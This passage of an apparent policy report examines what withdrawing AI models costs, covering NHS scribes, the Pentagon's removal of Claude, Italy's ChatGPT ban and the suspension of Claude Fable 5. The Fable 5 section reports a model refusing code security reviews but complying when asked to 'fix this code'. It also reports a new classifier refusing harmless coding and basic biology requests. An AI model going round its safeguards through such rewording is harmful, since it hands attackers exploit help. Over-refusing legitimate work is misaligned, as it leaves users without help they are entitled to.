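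That is far more than in the American study, where clinicians with scribes saw only about half an extra patient a week. But those clinicians worked in outpatient clinics, where managers fix the schedule in advance. In *Ambient voice technology in health care*, a summary of early findings from a national evaluation, Shand and Morris (2026) warn that saving a few minutes per consultation doesn't automatically create another appointment, and often just gives staff a short break.

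Stopping an AI scribe makes the day more tiring for clinicians who used the time it saved to work at a calmer pace. If managers have booked another patient into that time, the hospital also has to cancel that patient or run late. A hospital with 500 clinicians who each see one extra patient per shift would have to find room for up to 500 patients a day.

NHS contracts for AI scribes are already large. One NHS region's deal covers 70,000 clinicians and 1,239 GP practices, according to HSJ's *NHSE region signs AI scribe deal covering 15 trusts*. IT Brief UK's *NHS trusts launch major AI voice rollout for clinicians* (2026) reports that hospitals in Leicester and Northamptonshire have agreed a four-year programme for more than 10,000 clinicians and about 2.5 million outpatient appointments a year. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) claims a saving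 of two to three minutes per consultation, which would save the average clinician in that programme only about 8 to 12 hours a year in those appointments. The hospitals would therefore lose far less at first from withdrawing the tool than the number of clinicians suggests.

### AI inside patient records and image readers

NHS England prefers AI scribes built into patient-record software to separate products, according to Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*. Built-in scribes save clinicians from copying text between programs, but they make it harder to change supplier. A hospital can replace a separate scribe with another from the NHS's list of 19 suppliers. If the scribe comes with the record system, the hospital may have to wait for that system's maker to offer a different model.

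Patient-record software can also use AI to summarise a patient's history or draft replies to messages. In the American Medical Association's survey, 28% of doctors used AI for chart summaries and 19% for replies. If these features are withdrawn, doctors can still open the full chart, so they lose time but no information.

Dependence on AI for reading medical images varies more. The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices by 2025, most of them for radiology, but that count doesn't show how many hospitals use them. Only 17% of doctors in the survey used AI to help with diagnosis. Often the AI marks suspicious areas on a scan that a doctor reads anyway. If it stops, the doctor can carry on at once but may miss a few more findings, as in colonoscopy.

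Some screening programmes could come to depend heavily on AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI scored the scans and most of those with low scores went to only one radiologist, which cut the number of readings by 44%. If a programme reduced its radiologists' hours to match and then lost the AI, they would have to do 79% more readings, and new radiologists take years to train.

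### Computer downtime and medical-device recalls

Hospitals prepare to work without computers. US rules require them to have emergency plans for electronic patient data, and a typical plan includes paper forms and a read-only copy of recent records. When a cyberattack hit the US hospital chain Ascension in May 2024, staff worked largely on paper for weeks. Losing an AI tool usually disrupts work much less, because the records stay available.

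Downtime plans assume the system will come back. Staff can postpone routine appointments for a week and type up paper notes later. They can't do that indefinitely, so a permanent withdrawal also needs a plan for hiring people or seeing fewer patients.

Regulators can recall a dangerous medical device, though manufacturers usually start recalls themselves. A recall can mean removing the device or repairing it where it is, for example with a software update. Recalls suit AI image readers, which the FDA authorises one product at a time. AI scribes mostly fall outside the FDA's powers, because US law exempts many kinds of administrative software. In England, the NHS expects suppliers of scribes that summarise consultations to register them as medical devices, so the regulator there has more power over them.

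A recall also applies to a particular product, but several products may use the same underlying model. If that model had a dangerous flaw, regulators would need to find every device built on it. The federal search for Claude suggests this could take weeks.

Errors in a faulty AI scribe's notes remain after the scribe is switched off. Doctors in the DAX and Nabla trial said they occasionally saw clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts. UW Health's scribe has produced 208,447 notes. If it had been leaving out drug allergies, rechecking every note at three minutes each would take about 10,400 hours, or five people working full time for a year. UW Health could start with the patients at greatest risk, but only if it had recorded which notes the AI drafted.

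### Which uses could stop tomorrow

The times below are estimates, based on these cases and on how long it takes to recruit and train staff.

| Use | Fallback | Time to restore normal service |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chatbot from one provider | Another approved chatbot | Days |
| AI scribe, with no extra patients booked | Typing or dictation | The same day, with 15 to 20 minutes more work per clinician |
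| AI scribe that replaced human scribes or made room for more patients | Fewer appointments while the hospital recruits | Four to six months |
| AI that marks images for a doctor | The doctor reads them unaided | The same day |
| AI that replaces a second reader | More radiologists | Months with spare staff, years without |
| Call-centre bots and tools that help decide claims | Staff, if the agency still employs them | Unknown |

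The NHS's new triage tool, which directs patients to a GP, pharmacy or emergency department, is still easy to stop. In its first trial, at one GP practice, it cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%. Patients can still phone, so withdrawing the tool would bring back the longer queue. The NHS plans to offer the tool to all users of its app by April 2028. Phoning will then be a workable fallback only if practices have kept enough people to answer the phones.

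US agencies may have fewer staff to fall back on if an AI product is withdrawn. Brookings notes that the Trump administration explicitly linked AI to cuts in the federal workforce. Even where AI didn't replace the people who left, their absence will make it harder for an agency to answer calls or process claims without AI. To plan for a withdrawal, an agency would need to know which model each system uses and how many of its remaining staff can do the work without that system.

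## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

Most civilian agencies could replace Claude within days because their staff already had other chatbots. The Pentagon had relied on Claude alone for its classified networks, and removing it took about seven months.

### How the military came to rely on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks until early 2026. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

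In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security users. In July, it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and use spread quickly.

Claude also became part of the Maven Smart System, software from the defence contractor Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps the military choose targets. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. Claude ran on top of existing software, summarised information and had no connection to weapons.

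Anthropic had much less control over these copies of Claude than over the public ones. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down, and the government did not dispute this in court. If Anthropic had found a dangerous flaw, it could only have asked the Pentagon and its contractors to stop using the model.

### The orders of February and March 2026

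The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and argued that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that otherwise he would either ban the company or obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what national defence needs. The second threat suggests that the Pentagon valued the model highly, and a customer that depends heavily on a product may try to force the supplier to keep providing it.

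Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump issued his government-wide ban, which gave departments such as Defense six months to comply. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He gave the company up to six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

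Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. That week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). The deadline therefore fell at the start of September.

The Pentagon announced that the designation was "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026), but the military went on using Claude. The orders came on the eve of the war with Iran. In early March, according to Capital Brief, sources told The Washington Post that Claude remained a key part of the campaign through Maven, which was identifying and ranking targets in real time. CBS News also reported that the military had used Claude in the war after the order to phase it out (Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*).

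Without the phase-out period, the Pentagon would have lost its only publicly known language model on classified networks just as a war began. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for those networks. But on 8 June, more than three months later, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

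### What had to be replaced

Replacing everything that people had built around Claude took longer than replacing the model itself. Scientific American estimated that changing the model would take minutes, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that it was "simple to swap out the models".

Two people told Reuters, for an article in Air Force Times, that Maven used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Maven also relied on Claude while running, so a new model would have to work with prompts written for Claude.

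Pentagon staff had also built their own agents to search large amounts of data, and moving to another provider meant losing them. Developers lost Claude Code, which several people said was widely used at the Pentagon. One senior official said developers were frustrated but shouldn't have relied on a single tool.

The Pentagon then had to certify the replacements for military networks. Estimates of how long this would take varied widely:

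- One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems built on Anthropic's products could take months.
- Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.
- Kahn gave no figure for Claude, but said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

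If the Pentagon's later account is right, Saunders's estimate was too long for most of this work. Officials may have hurried because the order came from the top, or adding a new model to an already approved system may have required less review than approving a new system. The replacement companies also can't have needed the 18 months of vetting from scratch that Anthropic did, or they would not have been ready until the second half of 2027.

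Users also had to change their habits. People who had worked with Claude for months had learned which prompts gave poor results and which answers needed a second look. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias early in the change. The problem is easy to miss because a new model can appear to work normally while its users overlook its errors, and errors in software that helps choose targets could kill people.

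The Pentagon also had to find out where its contractors used Claude, so it ordered them to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. It chose to exclude the company entirely rather than ban only some uses. An appeals court later accepted that choice, partly because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty". When nobody has a complete list of where a model is used, a total ban may be quicker to carry out than a selective one, even though it also stops harmless uses.

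### Staff who put off the change

Reuters reported that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to create workflows. Each new workflow added to what had to be replaced. Others complied but called the change wasteful. One official said "no one wants to end their career over this".

The official said staff were now using Microsoft Excel to do some of Claude's former work by hand, such as searching large datasets for information. This was slower, but it shows that some of them still knew how to do the work without AI. Reuters spoke mostly to anonymous people with complaints, so its report can't show how common the delays or the return to Excel were.

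Some people delayed removing Claude because they thought the ban might not last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between switching quickly to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it later.

The bet was reasonable, because anyone who rushed to rebuild their work on another model risked wasting the effort. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determination, Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

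Customers would face the same choice if a developer suspended a dangerous model until it fixed the flaw. If the fix failed, customers who had waited would have lost the time they needed to switch to another model.

### Whether Claude was gone by October

Michael told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models and that the Pentagon would finish by the end of the month. He said the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or amount of use.

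On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had, by its own account, stopped using Anthropic's tools, and that it had needed to move its Maven work to other models (Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026)). But the BBC's sources said Maven was still using Claude the week before.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the first order | Status |
|---|---|---|
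| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth order the removal |
| 8 June | 101 | The Pentagon is still testing replacements |
| Start of September | About 186 | The 180-day deadline passes |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says about 90% has moved, including all of Maven |
| Late September | About 210 to 215 | Claude is still in use in Maven, according to the BBC's sources |
| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports the Pentagon's statement that it has stopped |

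Michael's account conflicts with that of the BBC's sources, and no published evidence shows which is right. If Michael is right, Maven had probably moved off Claude by early July, a little over four months after the order. If the BBC's sources are right, some use of Claude in Maven continued for about seven months.

On either account, the Pentagon finished removing Claude completely only after its deadline at the end of August. The removal ran late because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The last 10% matters more when a model is withdrawn for safety reasons than it did here, because a model that could help someone make a weapon would still be dangerous if only a few systems ran it.

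It is also unclear whether the replacements were better or worse than Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had a strong interest in presenting the change as a success. Before the deadline, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

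Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI use, did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox, so the comparison is little evidence of how the models themselves compare.

Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. He said it would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind its rivals. The Pentagon now wants several models available at once, which should make it easier to remove any one of them.

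### The court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the first law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But the court also said the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked, so the ruling did not require it to keep Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

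On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that AI models with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforced its terms.

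On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

The lawsuits did not stop the removal. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reports that from then on, defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the $200 million contract was worth.

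### Eight months to embed, seven months to remove

The Pentagon had used Claude under the July 2025 contract for about eight months when the orders came, and it needed a little over seven months to remove Claude. But military use began before the contract, so the comparison depends on which start date is used.

| Starting point | Use before the order | Months of removal per month of use |
|---|---|---|
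| Contract, July 2025 | About 8 months | About 0.9 |
| Claude Gov, March 2025 | About 12 months | About 0.6 |
| Approval for classified networks, late 2024 | About 15 months | About 0.5 |

The July starting point is probably the most useful, because Claude became widely embedded after the contract. But one case can't establish a general rate. A model used for four years wouldn't necessarily take almost four years to remove, because some of the work, such as certifying a replacement, might take about the same time regardless of how long people had used the old model.

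Many organisations could remove a model faster than the Pentagon because few need to certify software for classified networks. Microsoft, for example, gave its engineers 47 days to stop using Claude Code. The Pentagon was also fighting a war, so it had a strong reason not to interrupt a working system. The 180-day limit may also have slowed the change, since people given six months have little reason to finish in two. The seven months therefore partly reflect how long the Pentagon was willing to wait.

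Other removals could be slower or more harmful. The Pentagon could order its staff to stop using Claude and put heavy pressure on its contractors, whereas a regulator that withdrew a model from thousands of companies would have to rely on each company to remove it. Several rivals were also eager to supply the Pentagon, and because the objection was to Anthropic's terms, they could avoid it by offering different ones.

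Above all, the military kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements. The orderly migration took seven months, but that figure doesn't measure what the Pentagon would have lost if it had stopped using Claude on the first day. Analysts could have done some of the work in Excel, but they would have been working during a war without the speed that had made Claude useful in Maven.

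## When governments order an AI service switched off

Since 2023, several governments have ordered AI services switched off for the public. Companies have mostly obeyed quickly. Users usually lose access at once, but this depends on where the service is still running. By contrast, the Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared replacements.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. ChatGPT can't answer people without processing their data, so the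 order effectively banned the service there.

The Garante argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages, although OpenAI meant it for users over 13 (Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024)). None of these complaints was about dangerous capabilities.

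Italy's order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. OpenAI blocked connections from Italy on 31 March, four months after ChatGPT's launch.

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April and its executives spoke to the Garante by video two days later. Meanwhile, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini complained that young people and companies were using ChatGPT for work and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. On 11 April, the Garante set nine conditions (Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023)). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the order suspended. They required it to:

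- explain publicly how it used personal data for training, and show this notice to Italian users;
- let people object to that use, and correct or erase false information about themselves;
- change the legal basis it claimed for training on users' data;
- ask Italian users their age.

The other two, a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign, could wait until May.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after 28 days. OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form for refusing the use of personal data in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. These were mostly changes to notices, forms and sign-up pages, which a company can make much faster than it can retrain a model.

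The Garante's temporary ban had changed the product in four weeks, but a court annulled its fine after three years of proceedings. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 (Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026)). The ruling rested almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

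### Two studies of programmers, two answers

The ban came without warning and applied only in Italy, so economists could study it as a natural experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University analysed it twice, using public records of programmers' GitHub activity, and reached very different conclusions.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their preferred measure was releases, which are versions of a program ready for other people to install. Among users in Italy who listed an organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release fell by about 50% on the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably spent those two days looking for ways round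 the block.

The 50% fall in releases was from a low base. On an average day, about 2.4% of these users published one, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the effect amounts to roughly 23 missing releases over two days. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

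*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), the second paper, replaces the first. It covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It compares four working days before the ban with four after it and finds no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks).

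Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to correct. They also accept that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

The second paper is more convincing about overall output because it has over four times as many users and measures things they do more often. The first paper's main result depends on one rare event in one group over two days. But the gain for beginners is also uncertain, because it was only marginally significant on two of the three measures of output and shrank within days. The comparison also stops on 6 April, so it doesn't cover the ban's remaining three weeks.

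Researchers disagree about whether more activity on GitHub means more output. In a student thesis, Wiedmann compared 10,520 GitHub users in Italy and Germany and found that users affiliated with organisations recorded 12% more events after Italy banned ChatGPT. Wiedmann interpreted the extra events as a loss of efficiency, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky count most kinds of activity as output. Wiedmann also found 8.9% more coding errors on working days.

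None of the studies found a large fall in programmers' overall activity, though their findings otherwise differ widely. Most programmers had been working without ChatGPT five months earlier, and they could still use GitHub Copilot. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a shutdown would affect a team in 2026 that has handed whole tasks to agents.

### Getting round the ban

OpenAI recognised Italian users by their internet connections, so Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that the ban raised Google's index of VPN searches in Italy, which runs from 0 to 100, by 52 points on the first Monday and by an average of 21 points over the week.

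They also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are connecting from. Both papers report that use of Tor's bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, was about 9% higher that week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

A search for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one, and the researchers had no daily data on VPN use. The number of Italians who kept using ChatGPT during the ban is therefore unknown. The ban probably worked better in offices than at home, because many companies forbid VPNs on their devices and networks.

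In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used measures that detect AI-generated text and found that financial analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. Changes in the companies' fortunes are unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups covered the same ones.

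### The fall in share prices

An earlier version of that research, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), examined share prices by matching 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the EU and in the UK. Companies counted as highly exposed if they worked in information or in professional, scientific and technical services, where AI could help with many tasks. During the ban, shares in the highly exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than expected from the matched companies. Smaller and newer companies also did worse than larger and older ones. The Italian stock market as a whole did not react significantly.

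A month without a chatbot can't plausibly cost a company 9% of its value. Even losing all its profit for a month would reduce the value of a company worth 20 times its annual profit by only about 0.4%. Investors may have expected further bans or tougher rules, or something unrelated may have hurt these companies at the same time. A general fall in technology shares is a less likely explanation, because the matched companies came from the same industries.

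The shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues think investors may have remained unsure about Italian regulation. If so, part of the cost of a temporary ban comes from fear of another one and remains after the service is restored.

### Replika, DeepSeek and Grok

The Garante had already issued a similar order against the companion app Replika on 2 February 2023, mainly because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It suspended the order on 22 June, on conditions that included age checks. The order applied only to Italy, but Replika's developer then removed erotic role-play for users worldwide.

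DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was less cooperative than OpenAI, telling the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and set no end date. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But R1 is an open-weight model, so people in Italy could still run a copy themselves or use one hosted by another company.

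Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January, after people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after promises of stronger safeguards. The blocks applied to internet connections in the two countries, so people could bypass them with a VPN, as in Italy.

Grok was more than two years old by then, but the image tools that caused the trouble were much newer. A government could have got most of the benefit of a full shutdown by ordering only those tools switched off. The Garante chose a milder response and warned people who use platforms such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to make fake images and recordings of real people (Garante Privacy, 2026).

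### Three days of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. It took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

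This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm explains that checking passports at login would not have been enough, because requests also reach a model through APIs, companies' internal tools and autonomous agents, any of which might be acting for a foreign employee.

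An order aimed at foreigners therefore cut off Americans as well. If AI companies start to verify nationality, a government could cut off some users and not others. A withdrawal would then do less harm at home, which might make governments more willing to order one.

Developers found that automated work had stopped mid-task, and companies hurried to switch to other models, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Security teams had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. By Sunday, more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives had signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026)). They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders.

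The research firm Forrester thought the damage to large companies was probably small. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most companies had not yet built the models into their products in any meaningful way, and warns that the next suspension may come later in a model's life.

Some companies may have been using Fable 5 before anyone there had decided to rely on it. Greenberg Traurig notes that software can be set to adopt the newest model automatically. Customers who want time to see whether a new model will stay available could turn that setting off.

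Customers also faced false information about the models' return. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrects its own earlier report that Fable 5 had come back on 18 June with nationality checks. Both models were still offline on 22 June. A customer who believed the first report might have stopped preparing a substitute.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

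The government feared that hostile actors could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Forrester, citing the security expert Katie Moussouris, reports that Fable 5 had refused to review code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". The method required several steps and manual work.

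Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and the results ordinary. It later tested older models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic also argued that no safeguard is perfect, and that withdrawing models over flaws this minor would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It complained that the directive gave no details and that the government had shared its evidence only verbally. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

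If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension did little to stop attackers, who could have used other models for the same work. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. Its tests also covered only the technique in Amazon's report, and on 12 June the government could not have known whether someone would soon find a broader technique.

A suspension of a few days to investigate was therefore defensible, especially while so few companies depended on the model. A 19-day suspension is harder to justify, because Anthropic had pointed out on the first evening that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government may have had further evidence, but it published none that would settle the question.

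### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government probably found this easier to approve because it knew who would be using the model. Axios reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5, although other agencies had decided it was safe.

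The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back soon afterwards.

Before the controls were lifted, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passed those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to:

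- give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release;
- tell it quickly about serious ways round the safeguards;
- supply staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging such flaws. The scale would measure how much a flaw adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack takes and how easily others could find the method. The flaw that triggered the suspension would probably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. The scale could help a government choose between a filter and a full withdrawal.

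Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Some users also found that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. A company that had tested the model in its first three days would have had to test it again.

The government also began to intervene earlier. It asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, according to DW. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. Limiting a model's release can delay useful work, but it doesn't interrupt anything people have already built.

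### Whether governments can switch AI off

None of these orders gave users any notice. The table shows how old each product was, how long the order or block lasted, and whether people could get around it.

| Product and place | Time since launch | Duration | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | More than five years | 20 weeks | Unknown |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Four months | 28 days | VPN or Tor |
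| DeepSeek R1, Italy | Ten days | No end date set | Copies of the model |
| Grok, Malaysia | More than two years | 12 days | VPN |
| Grok, Indonesia | More than two years | 22 days | VPN |
| Fable 5, worldwide | Three days | 19 days | None known |

Governments can get an AI service switched off at short notice, but only the US order removed a model everywhere, because the US had authority over its developer. Once Anthropic stopped running Fable 5, people couldn't reach it even with a VPN. Italy could only make ChatGPT harder to reach from within the country.

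A national block is enough if a regulator wants a company to fix its privacy notices, because losing most of a country's users puts enough pressure on the company. If a model can help someone make a weapon, a block would stop casual users, but a determined attacker could use a VPN or work from another country. Only a government with authority over the developer could force a complete withdrawal, and even that government could not recall an open-weight model.

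Replika and Grok show that governments also act against older products. But they are weak evidence that an older product is easy to withdraw, because neither was known to be one that many businesses depended on for their work. The three products that were more important for work were all blocked within four months of release.

Most of the blocks also ended within weeks, after the company made or promised fairly modest changes. Users who expected a block to end soon could wait, as some Pentagon staff did when they delayed replacing Claude. Users could also turn to other products in the meantime. Italian programmers still had Copilot, and Anthropic's customers still had Opus 4.8 and every rival model.

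Even under these conditions, opposition formed quickly. A deputy prime minister criticised the ChatGPT ban within days, and the executives sent their letter about Fable 5 after only two days. Neither government gave way at once, but neither had to hold out for long. A government would find it much harder to keep a service switched off if the flaw took a year to fix, particularly if companies had already spent a year building on the model.

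## Withdrawing one model or a capability that many providers offer

When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's customers could still use its older models or buy from OpenAI or Google. If every provider had been forced to stop offering AI that writes software, those customers would have had to write the software themselves.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an insurer uses a model that saves it $1,000 a day compared with having people do the work. The best rival model would save it $900 a day. Switching to the rival costs $5,000 in staff time and takes five days, during which the insurer has no AI. The table shows the insurer's losses if a government withdraws only the insurer's current model, and if it withdraws every model.

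| Length of withdrawal | One model, and the insurer switches | One model, and the insurer waits | Every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $10,500 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 19 days | $11,400 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| 100 days | $19,500 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Over 100 days, losing one model costs about a fifth as much as losing them all. Over ten days, the insurer would do slightly better to wait than to switch to the rival. Switching becomes cheaper than waiting after about 11 days, but the insurer has to decide before it knows how long the withdrawal will last. If it had already tested the rival, it could switch almost at once and lose little more than $100 a day.

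The figures in the last column are too low for an insurer that no longer employs people who can do the work. Without the AI, claims would go unanswered, and the insurer would lose more than its savings from AI.

### How many firms have a second provider

Ramp, a company that manages business spending, can see which AI providers its US customers pay. Ramp's article *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 16% of these customers paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. About 79% of those that paid Anthropic also paid OpenAI.

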